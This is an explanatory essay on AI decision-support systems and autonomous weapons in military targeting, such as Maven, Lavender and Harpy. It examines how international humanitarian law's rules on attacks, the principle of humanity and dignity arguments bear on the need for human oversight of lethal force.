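# Human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and the principle of humanity in international humanitarian law

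## AI in targeting and the law that governs attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting or have left it. It rests partly on a principle of humanity, which limits suffering and protects life and dignity, and which the law balances against military necessity. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, identify and rank the people and objects they may attack. They also have weapons that, once activated, select and strike targets without further human action. Many states, lawyers and ethicists hold that the principle of humanity requires people to exercise judgement over such uses of force. Whether it does, and how much judgement it requires, depends partly on what these systems do in actual targeting and on what the law already requires of the people who run the targeting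 process.

In the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence data and supports targeting. That is ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, as Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. However, Chatham House cautioned in *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) that the exact use of Maven and other AI tools in Iran was unclear. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets.

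### One target, from search to damage assessment

Armed forces choose what to attack through a staff process. The US version, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, the development and ranking of targets, the analysis of available weapons and forces, the commander's decision, the planning and execution of the mission, and the assessment of its results. Staff use this "deliberate" cycle for targets they know about in advance. For targets that turn up during current operations, they use a quicker "dynamic" process, which in US joint forces follows the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, as the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* explains. Staff have to answer much the same questions in both processes. Suppose a headquarters is hunting for rocket launchers, and one of them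 stands in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

Militaries can use AI to help find targets. The systems described in *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) include Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and runs image- and language-recognition models on the combined data. According to the company, users can also set rules that trigger an alert, for instance when heavy vehicles gather at a site.

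Staff then have to identify what they have found, since a launcher under a tarpaulin may look much like a delivery truck. Image-recognition models classify objects by their resemblance to examples in the training data, and their accuracy can drop sharply when the scene changes. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to set a minimum time for human decisions on lethal force, cites Maven's image model as an example. The model was trained on pictures of the US campaign in Afghanistan, and when staff applied it to refugee movements in Ukraine, it was of little use until the training data included satellite images of Ukraine.

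The next step is to nominate the target, which means proposing it for the commander's list and giving reasons. In the US process for planning air strikes, this stage takes about 24 hours of a 72-hour cycle, and staff have done most of it in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue in *Beyond Targeting* that a single shared record would remove the version errors that now risk harming civilians or friendly troops. Other software generates the nominations itself.

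Before anyone approves the strike, staff assess whether it would be lawful and how many civilians it might harm. In US practice, a military lawyer advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) says that some states have computerised the estimate of civilian casualties, and that their commanders use it as one source of information among others. An estimate for the warehouse will be badly wrong if nobody has recorded that families are sheltering inside.

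A commander, or someone with delegated authority, then approves or refuses the strike. Maven also helps move approvals through the chain of command. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in a March 2026 post, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI tools can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. Once a person has approved a strike, Maven can send the target data and fire order straight to an artillery unit. AI may also guide the last part of the attack. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its run after jamming has cut the link to its pilot.

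After the strike, analysts assess the damage and decide whether to attack again. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the think tank RUSI, lists post-strike assessment among the tasks that AI tools in Maven support, along with data fusion, tracking, matching weapons to targets and estimating collateral damage. The results of the assessment are used to draw up the next target list, so missing civilian deaths can also distort later estimates.

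A mistake made early in the targeting process can go uncorrected through every later step. On 28 February 2026 a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, cited by Klare, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. RUSI's analysts say the apparent cause was faulty historical data. They call this a human error, but say AI-enabled tools almost certainly had some part in the tracking, modelling or choice of weapon. If they are right, whoever approved the strike relied on a description of the building that was already false.

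AI also changes how many people look at each target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a 20-person team at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. This comparison covers staff numbers but not how many mistakes each team made.

### Three kinds of system

An AI decision-support system is software that gives people analysis or recommendations, such as proposed targets, but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. This process does not require AI,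 and the ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

The wider term "AI-enabled weapon" covers any weapon, or any targeting process used with a weapon, in which AI helps find, identify, select or engage targets. It therefore includes targeting software and autonomous weapons that run on AI, but not landmines. States are still negotiating how to define autonomous weapons, but three existing systems illustrate how the categories differ.

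The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a warship at close range. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at objects that match the profile of an incoming missile. The crew chooses when to switch this mode on but not the individual shots, though in guns of this type a person can normally watch the engagement and cancel it. The usual target, a missile, is military by nature, and civilians are seldom close to it.

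The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area while it searches for a target. It detects radar emissions and dives at their source. Its operators set the area and the type of target before launch, but they do not know which radar it will strike, when it will strike, or what will be nearby. A radar beside a clinic emits the same signal as one in a desert. In the warehouse example, people identified the target and then approved the strike. Harpy operators give their approval before the weapon identifies a specific target, so any assessment of the risk to civilians has to cover every radar it could plausibly strike.

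Lavender, an Israel Defense Forces system, proposes people as targets. Wood and colleagues describe it as a database that gives each person a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence, then flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures. Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike, and has played down the software as little more than a spreadsheet.

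Under these definitions, the ship's gun is an autonomous weapon and Lavender is not a weapon. But Lavender nominates people who may be at home among their neighbours, while the gun shoots at missiles over the sea, so a system's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to the danger it poses to civilians. Wood and colleagues add that the two kinds of system tend to go wrong in different ways. The main worry with autonomous weapons of limited scope is whether they are reliable. Software that nominates targets raises the further worry that people will leave it to decide who might live or die.

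### The rules on attacks

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49(1) defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the ship's gun falls under the same rules as the loitering munition. The ICRC's published study of customary law lists the equivalent rules by number.

| Rule | In plain words | Additional Protocol I | ICRC customary rule |
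|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | 1 and 7 |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Do not attack without aiming at a specific military objective, or with means that nobody can aim or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires | Article 51(4) | 11 to 13 |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 |
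| Precautions in attack | Take constant care to spare civilians, and do everything feasible to check the target, reduce the harm and call off an attack that proves unlawful | Article 57 | 15 to 21 |

Applying the principle of distinction depends on facts that change. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front meets the test while it is carrying them. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on their status and conduct, so a high risk score, which records a statistical pattern, does not settle the question.

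The proportionality rule requires those responsible for an attack to forecast the civilian harm and compare it with the expected military advantage. The forecast must cover all the harm they can reasonably foresee, including indirect harm such as the effects of a power cut on a hospital. Software can help with the forecast. Whether the expected deaths are "excessive" compared with the advantage of destroying one launcher is a different kind of question, and a casualty estimate provides only one side of that comparison.

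The duty of precaution falls expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it continues after they have given the order. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC concludes from rules like this one that human beings must determine whether an attack is lawful, even if machines carry out some of the technical tasks. For autonomous weapons, it holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might carry out would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges disagreement about when an attack begins, but anyone who dates it from the moment the weapon selects a target will struggle to say which person assessed whether the attack was lawful.

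Additional Protocol I governs international armed conflicts (those between states) and binds the states that have joined it. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they are still bound by customary law, which comes from general practice that states accept as legally binding. Customary law includes the core of all four rules in the table, and it also binds both sides in a war between a state and an organised armed group. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024) explains that the legal classification of a conflict determines which treaty and customary rules apply. Treaty and customary law differ in places. In cases of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian, whereas the ICRC describes the general duty as an assessment of whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack. That difference could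 matter a good deal for software that produces probabilities.

### Oversight, control and judgement

Human oversight is the general term for people supervising, approving, limiting or stopping what an AI system does. Human control is the narrower term for a person's power to determine, limit and stop what a weapon does. Human judgement is a person's own assessment of whether a use of force is lawful and right in the circumstances.

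A person can exercise judgement over an attack without having control of the weapon, and vice versa. A commander who thinks carefully about the radars in an area before launching a munition that nobody can recall has exercised judgement, but has no control after launch. A sailor with a finger on the cancel switch of an automatic gun has control, but may have no time to assess any single shot.

Human oversight is usually described in terms of a "loop". ARI takes its version from the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. A person is "in the loop" when the system stops and waits for approval, "on the loop" when someone supervises the system and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when nobody can observe and correct it in time. An officer working through Lavender's list is in the loop, the crew of a supervised ship's gun is on it, and the people who launched a Harpy are out of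 it once the weapon begins its search. The distinction depends on the time between a failure and its correction, so a crew that is on the loop on paper may be out of it when a missile is seconds away. The terms describe a person's place in the sequence of events, but not what that person knows or has considered.

Two accidents with the US Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how human oversight can fail. In the first, a Patriot unit whose operator had less than ten seconds to act shot down a British Tornado. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was in a mode in which that order led directly to an engagement, so it fired on another friendly aircraft although no one had decided to shoot. According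 to the study that ARI cites, the director either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure.

The ICRC warns that targeting software can reduce a person to a "human rubber stamp", who launches an attack solely on the basis of the system's output instead of weighing all the information reasonably available. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Another is that the screen may show too little information. Suppose an officer deciding whether to strike a warehouse sees a set of coordinates, the label "rocket launcher", a casualty estimate and a button. She has full control over whether the attack goes ahead. But to judge the strike, she would also need to know how old the image is and who else uses the building, and she would need the time to ask and the authority to refuse. If she presses the button without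 any of that, she has approved the attack without making any of the assessments that the rules on attacks require.

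## What the principle of humanity requires

The rules on attacks set out what an officer must assess when deciding whether to attack. None explicitly requires a person, rather than software, to make that assessment, or specifies how thorough it must be. People who think the law requires human assessment often rely on the principle of humanity. But no treaty defines the principle, and lawyers disagree about whether it adds anything to the detailed rules. Much of their disagreement goes back to a few texts and rulings from between 1868 and 2000.

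### From exploding bullets to the Yugoslavia tribunal

In 1868, at Russia's proposal, a military commission met in St Petersburg to consider banning certain projectiles. The preamble to the resulting *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many soldiers as possible is enough to do this. It reasons that a weapon that needlessly worsens the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond that aim, so using it is contrary to the "laws of humanity". The parties therefore agreed not to use explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes in wars among themselves.

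*Principle Superfluous Injury Unnecessary Suffering* (2021) notes that lawyers now consider the ban out of date and value the declaration for its preamble. The preamble condemns only suffering that has no military use, and it concerns soldiers, not civilians. In a statement on the *140th Anniversary of the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration* (2008), the ICRC observed that the delegates looked for the point at which the necessities of war "ought to yield" to humanity, which is different from balancing the two. It also noted that they banned a weapon that no army had yet used in battle.

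The Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens, came out of a deadlock at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. States could not agree whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful combatants or outlaws whom the occupier could execute. As a compromise, they added the clause to the preamble of a convention on land warfare. Under it, people in cases the convention did not cover remained protected by international law, as derived from the usages of civilised nations, "the laws of humanity" and the requirements of public conscience. The legal scholar Theodor Meron, quoted in *When state practice does not exist* (2021), writes that the clause was first meant for people under occupation, especially armed resisters, and that lawyers later applied it to all of IHL.

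In 1977 states moved the Martens Clause into the body of Additional Protocol I, as Article 1(2). Where no treaty covers a case, international law still protects civilians and combatants through custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol gives two reasons for keeping the clause: without it, a state might assume that anything the treaties do not forbid is allowed, and the drafters wanted the principles to keep applying as circumstances and technology changed.

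The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered the Martens Clause in its advisory opinion on the *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The judges found no treaty or custom that banned nuclear weapons as such, so they turned to the general law of armed conflict. They identified two "cardinal principles". The first is that states must never attack civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. The second is that states must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm than is needed to achieve a legitimate military objective. The judges cited the clause in support, called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, and treated it as customary law.

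However, the clause did not decide the case. The judges wrote that an "overriding consideration of humanity" was central to the law, and that the use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with its requirements. They then split seven to seven, and on the president's casting vote the Court held that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this applied in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

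The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) made more use of the Martens Clause in *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), a case about the killing of Bosnian Muslim civilians in the village of Ahmići in 1993. The judges accepted that humanity and public conscience had not become independent sources of international law, but held that a court must refer to them whenever a rule of IHL is "not sufficiently rigorous or precise". They applied this to the rules on precautions, and concluded that those rules should be read to leave as little discretion to attack as possible. For example, a series of strikes on military targets that each harm some civilians might be unlawful as a whole, even if each strike on its own is only of doubtful legality.

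The judges also used the clause to find a new customary rule. Custom normally depends on general practice, but the judges said the demands of humanity can make up for scant practice. The rule concerned reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to force an enemy back into compliance. The judges held that custom had come to forbid reprisals against civilians in combat zones, even for states outside the Protocol. They cited military manuals, a 1970 resolution of the UN General Assembly, the many ratifications of the Protocol, and how rarely states had claimed a right to such reprisals.

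*Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, and the ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* argues that the tribunal was making law, not just identifying it, when it found a customary ban on reprisals in Kupreškić. The judges acknowledged that they did not need the customary rule, since both Croatia and Bosnia had ratified treaties that banned reprisals. That makes Kupreškić a weak precedent for deriving new duties from humanity. Its more modest holding, that humanity helps to interpret imprecise rules, does not depend on what the judges said about reprisals.

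### Humanity and military necessity

Humanity and military necessity overlap, although they are often described as opposites. The ICRC's guidance *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) takes its definitions of both principles from the British military manual. Military necessity permits only force that is not otherwise unlawful and is required to make the enemy submit as soon as possible with the least loss of life and resources. Humanity forbids suffering, injury and destruction that are not actually necessary for legitimate military purposes. Bombing the warehouse after the launcher has left would therefore violate both principles. They conflict only when a strike would be useful, for instance when the launcher is still there and families are sheltering beside it.

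The ICRC holds that humanity and military necessity "underlie and inform" all of IHL and guide the interpretation of every rule, although they cannot override a specific provision. Courts sometimes reason this way. Staiano's *Principles of Humanity* (2025) describes how International Criminal Court judges in the Ntaganda case used the Martens Clause to conclude that IHL exists partly to reduce the suffering that war causes. They then held that the war crimes of rape and sexual slavery also cover victims who belong to the perpetrator's own armed force. Staiano adds that using the clause to widen a crime may conflict with the principle that nobody should be punished for conduct that was not criminal at the time.

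Others use "humanity" as a name for particular rules. The Australian Defence Force's guidance notes that the avoidance of unnecessary suffering is often called the principle of humanity, and international tribunals have mostly invoked the principle when condemning torture and other inhumane treatment. On this reading, a weapon and its users satisfy the principle if the weapon does not cause needless suffering and the users treat captives and the wounded humanely. A third group of scholars regards humanity as a consideration that may inspire the people who write the law but does not bind anyone by itself.

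The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt combines parts of these views. In *Military necessity and humanity in international humanitarian law* (2010), he accepts that the two principles underlie all of IHL, but argues that the existing rules already contain them and that they do not apply in addition to those rules. He describes each rule as a "delicate balance" that states have struck between their need to fight effectively and their wish to avoid unnecessary harm. On this view, a lawyer who applies a rule and then appeals to humanity for a stricter result would be counting humanity twice.

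The ban on poison shows why this view is attractive. Poison might kill entrenched soldiers at little risk to the attacker, but states banned it anyway, and a commander cannot escape the ban by pleading military necessity. Schmitt argues that humanity cannot override the agreed rules either. His argument works less well for rules that states left open. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to check a target, and the proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm. States agreed on these words without settling what they require in each case, so someone has to decide, and humanity is one of the considerations the words were meant to reflect.

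Lawyers also disagree about which way the balance is tilting. *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?* (Reeves and Thurnher, 2013) warns that several debates, including the one about autonomous weapons, may be starting to overemphasize humanity. Françoise Hampson, a British scholar whose work the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* (2025) discusses, thought it counterproductive to interpret the law so strictly that nobody could fight lawfully, because people would fight regardless. At a conference in Bruges in November 2024, ICRC vice-president Gilles Carbonnier raised the opposite concern, that some states and armed groups now define military advantage broadly, leave out indirect civilian harm and treat precautions as optional. Both complaints could be correct, because Carbonnier's is mostly about how belligerents behave rather than what lawyers write.

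### Must a soldier capture an enemy who could safely be captured?

The disagreement over the principle matters most where no detailed rule settles the question. IHL permits attacks on enemy fighters until they are *hors de combat*, meaning they have surrendered, been captured or been disabled by wounds or sickness. No treaty expressly requires soldiers to consider capturing them first. If the principle of humanity adds anything to the written rules, it might do so on this point.

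In Section IX of its 2009 guidance, the ICRC argued that the principle of humanity limits the force that may be used even against lawful targets. Fighters have no protection against attack, but in the ICRC's view this does not give anyone an unlimited right to kill them. The force used against them "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". One of its examples is an unarmed civilian sitting in a restaurant and using a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. He is a lawful target because he is taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the other side firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to arrest him without extra risk to themselves or to bystanders. In that case, the ICRC says, killing him would "defy basic notions of humanity".

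The ICRC qualified this position by saying that soldiers do not have to take additional risks to capture an armed enemy alive. It also said that in large battles between organised forces, the principles are unlikely to restrict force beyond what specific rules already require. They matter more as a force gains control over the place and circumstances of an operation, and most when it is pursuing selected individuals in conditions that resemble policing.

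Even so, the section split the experts the ICRC consulted. Some held that soldiers may kill only where capture is impossible, while others insisted that IHL contains no duty to capture. *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) recounts how Schmitt, its author, who had presented one of the project's main background papers, withdrew his name after reading the final draft. W. Hays Parks, a US colonel and law-of-war expert, subtitled his critique "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". Parks argued that the idea of a duty to capture came from a single ICRC lawyer, Jean Pictet, and had lain dormant for almost four decades after others rejected it in the 1970s.

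The critics have two main arguments. The first, made by Schmitt, is that Article 57 expressly requires attackers to choose, among military objectives offering a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least, but states wrote no equivalent rule for combatants. The second is that when armed forces prefer capture, they do so for policy reasons, such as obtaining intelligence, not because they think the law requires it. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) concludes that soldiers may use lethal force against an enemy fighter as a first resort. According to Reeves and Thurnher, the prevailing view among legal scholars is that attackers have no duty to consider capture.

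Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, argues that the law forbids killing when it is manifestly unnecessary. His conclusion is much the same as the ICRC's, but he thinks the ICRC relied too heavily on general principles. He bases his argument on two articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 35 prohibits methods and means of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, including, in his reading, those who are completely defenceless. In one of his examples, special forces find an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoot him in the head, though they could easily seize him. In another, soldiers under no time pressure drop grenades on an enemy fighter who has a handgun but is stuck at the bottom of a well. Goodman does not claim that every violation would be a war crime.

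Goodman concedes that the critics have a point about the lack of explicit treaty text and supporting practice. But he notes that they have produced little evidence of states claiming a right to kill people they could plainly capture without danger. No expert in the ICRC's consultations defended killing unarmed enemies in that situation. The strongest judicial support for a duty to use less harmful means is a 2006 decision by Israel's High Court of Justice, which held that forces may not attack a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities if they can use such means. The judges accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous. The ruling concerned civilians who take part in fighting, so it does not settle the question for combatants generally.

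Article 35 may also not cover the decision to shoot. *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013), published on the law blog Opinio Juris, disputes Goodman's use of a study by Henri Meyrowitz. When Meyrowitz wrote about unnecessary deaths, he meant deaths caused by weapons that leave a disabled soldier certain to die of his wounds after the battle. The delegates in St Petersburg framed the problem the same way. Goodman's reading requires the rule to apply to a soldier's choice between killing and capturing, even when the soldier uses an ordinary rifle.

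Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, rejects the duty but reaches some of the same results as Goodman. He would treat fighters whom the enemy has effectively captured as already *hors de combat*, so soldiers could not attack them even before a formal surrender. That would probably protect an unarmed man surrounded by rifles, but it might not protect the man in the restaurant, whom nobody has yet reached. The critics have the stronger argument about what the treaties expressly require. But the two sides disagree about few cases, mainly operations in which the attackers control the area and have time to choose.

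Those are also conditions in which an armed force might use software to pick out individuals. A drone can strike a man but cannot take him prisoner. If the ICRC is right, an officer who receives a man's name and address from a targeting system, in territory her side controls, must ask whether troops could arrest him instead. If Schmitt is right, she need not consider arrest, but she still has to know whether the man is a lawful target and whether he is already *hors de combat*. She could not learn from a score based on last month's phone records that he is now lying wounded.

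### The Martens Clause and autonomous weapons

*Heed the Call* (2018), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause. It said the principles of humanity require humane treatment and respect for human life and dignity. Machines, it argued, cannot treat people humanely because they lack both compassion, which makes people reluctant to kill, and the legal and ethical judgement to assess a particular situation. As evidence of public conscience, the report cited opinion polls and statements by governments, scientists and religious leaders. It called on states to adopt a treaty that bans these weapons and preserves human control over the use of force.

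The argument must address the opening words of Article 1(2), which limit the clause to cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch answered that existing treaties regulate autonomous weapons only in general terms and contain no rules written for them. It also cited the precedent of 1995, when states banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them regularly, after a campaign that appealed to humanity and public conscience.

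Schmitt had already replied to an earlier version of this argument in a 2013 article subtitled *A Reply to the Critics*. He wrote that the clause, by its own terms, applies only in the absence of treaty law. He saw it as a failsafe for gaps in the law, not as an overarching principle that lawyers must consider in every case. In his view, the clause was important when there were few treaties on weapons, but it has little application now that many treaty rules govern them. An autonomous weapon must be capable of being aimed at a specific military target, it must not cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

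Whether autonomous weapons are "covered" depends on the question. Existing rules plainly cover whether such a weapon may hit civilians, and the ICJ held in 1996 that the established rules apply to all weapons, including "those of the future", which supports Schmitt's position. But no treaty rule expressly addresses whether a machine may select and kill a lawful target, such as an enemy soldier, without a person deciding on that particular death. This is the kind of gap Human Rights Watch describes.

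A gap in the law does not show that the clause fills it with a ban. The ICJ observed that states make weapons unlawful by prohibiting them, so a weapon does not need special permission. If humanity and public conscience could outlaw a weapon by themselves, nuclear weapons would have been a strong candidate. The judges described these weapons as capable of destroying civilisation and noted that most states in the General Assembly wanted a ban, but still found no comprehensive prohibition. The 1868 declaration and the laser ban also give little support for reading a ban into the clause. In both cases, humanity was a reason for states to write a new rule, and that rule made the weapon unlawful for them.

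Staiano quotes an earlier ICRC suggestion that a weapon not covered by existing rules would violate the Martens Clause if it contravened the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. Staiano does not accept this, because states disagree on what the clause means. Australia, one of the few states that include the clause in their legal reviews of new weapons, said in 2018 that it reads the clause narrowly, as preserving customary law.

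Staiano proposes using the clause as an aid to interpretation instead. She starts from Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which limits the choice of weapons and methods, and derives a general principle that armed forces must balance military necessity with humanity. She argues that states should apply this principle when they review AI decision-support systems under Article 36. A system might pass because people keep meaningful control over its recommendations, but Staiano also lists alternatives, such as adequate safeguards in the development of the algorithms and the correction of known errors. A state could therefore argue that better software meets the standard without better human judgement. She calls the approach a stopgap until states agree on a treaty.

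The interpretive holding in Kupreškić supports a requirement of human judgement more directly. Article 57's "everything feasible" standard is imprecise. If the ICTY was right to read such rules in favour of civilians, an officer should not be able to say that checking the warehouse was unfeasible merely because the software had given her twenty more targets to approve that hour. Her superiors chose that pace and could slow it. The tribunal's remarks about repeated attacks are also relevant, because a headquarters that approves hundreds of doubtful target nominations could create an unlawful pattern even if each approval looks defensible. However, the judges were not considering AI, and a state that follows Schmitt would deny that the principle of humanity can tighten Article 57 in this way.

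In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, its position paper on AI, the ICRC bases the legal requirement for human control mainly on the rules for attacks, rather than on the Martens Clause. It presents dignity and moral responsibility separately, as ethical reasons. It says states must take "humanity" and "public conscience" into account when they make choices about new military technology.

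The readings of the principle lead to different requirements for a government's forces. If humanity is only a name for the rules on unnecessary suffering and humane treatment, an autonomous weapon that kills quickly and that reliably spares people who surrender would comply with it, and any duty to keep a person in charge would have to come from another source. If humanity is a consideration without legal force, it can give states a reason to adopt a rule on human control but cannot replace one. If it guides the interpretation of existing rules, it can require more careful checking, more information and more time before an attack, depending on how much each rule leaves open to interpretation. None of these readings by itself makes it unlawful for a weapon to select a target without a person's approval. That would require humanity to be an independent source of law, which the judges in Kupreškić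 said it was not.

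## Dignity and mercy as reasons for human oversight

Many people who want human oversight of weapons argue on moral grounds, because a killing can be lawful and still be wrong. One argument is based on the dignity of the person killed, and another on the mercy a human attacker might have shown. Neither depends on machines making mistakes, which is partly why Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, urge campaigners to put dignity first. An objection to a weapon's poor accuracy no longer applies once engineers improve the weapon, and it implies that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as no civilians are harmed.

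Suppose a sensor operator, who works the camera on an armed drone, has been watching an enemy soldier for several minutes. The soldier has left his rifle in a dugout and is sitting by a stream with his boots off. He has not surrendered and is not wounded, so he is still a lawful target, and a drone cannot take him prisoner. The operator can tell her crew to hold fire, whereas an autonomous drone with a target profile for that army's uniform would strike him.

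### The dignity argument

An early version of the dignity argument comes from Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He holds that people and states have a duty not to hand a machine the authority to start using lethal force, because taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, put the point in terms of human rights. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks whether machines can target properly and then, supposing they can, whether they should hold the power of life and death at all. The argument runs like this:

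1. Killing a person respects their dignity only if someone capable of moral judgement has weighed that death.
2. A machine cannot weigh a death.
3. So if a machine picks out who dies, and no person has weighed the death, the killing violates the victim's dignity, however accurate the machine is.

Heyns would forbid full autonomy even though he calls human compliance with IHL "appallingly low" and says that technology which improved it would bring significant gains. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains that for Heyns the target loses dignity by becoming an object to destroy, with nobody to appeal to, and the people in whose name the weapon kills lose theirs because they no longer have the chance to make a moral choice.

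The argument still has prominent supporters. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) cites Pope Leo XIV, who warned in his encyclical of May 2026 against delegating decisions over force to machines, and the UN Secretary-General, who has called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that must not be crossed". Owuamanam argues that although a person may authorise the system, at the moment of death no one "holds that death in conscience".

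Few people dispute the second premise. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, frames the issue as one of consciousness, which makes the premise easier to defend than if it rested on intelligence. Current language models can write a competent paragraph about what the soldier's death would mean to his family, so anyone who relies on the premise must believe that writing such a paragraph is different from grasping what it describes.

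In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) accepts that machines do not weigh whether to kill, but uses this point against critics of autonomous weapons. He argues that such a weapon decides nothing and only carries out rules that people gave it, such as to fire if the camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95%. Whoever chose the rules and launched the drone has therefore decided to kill the people it kills. Heller notes that even Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes these weapons, grants that one person can use a robot as a tool to try to kill another, even if nobody yet knows who the other person will be.

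Much then depends on whether "that death" in the first premise means the death of the man by the stream or the deaths of any enemy soldiers the drone finds in this valley this afternoon. Heyns's writing allows both readings. In a 2016 chapter that Heller quotes, Heyns wrote that in each instance a human being "should decide afresh" whether to use force. In the 2017 article he accepts autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", which he takes to mean that people are the real decision-makers, to the extent that others can hold them to account if something goes wrong. A commander who sets the area, the hours and the target profile might meet that standard without thinking about the man by the stream.

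The ICRC has leaned towards the stricter reading. In a 2018 paper on ethics, which Heller also quotes, it contrasted two instructions. The first is an order to attack a specific armoured vehicle at a particular street corner now. The second activates a weapon that will attack some vehicle of that type, somewhere within a set area, during the next few hours. The ICRC suggested that a user who gives the second instruction is not applying their intent to each attack.

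### Shells, mines and torpedoes

Under the strict reading, much ordinary warfare seems wrong. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. The Cold War CAPTOR mine lay in deep water and released a torpedo at any vessel that sounded like a Soviet submarine. Infantry and artillery use "barrage fire" to cover an area without aiming at anyone in particular. Heller argues that the crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet know no more about the people below than an autonomous weapon's operator would. If a gunner shelled the bank of the stream on the chance that someone was there, the soldier would die without anyone having considered whether to kill him.

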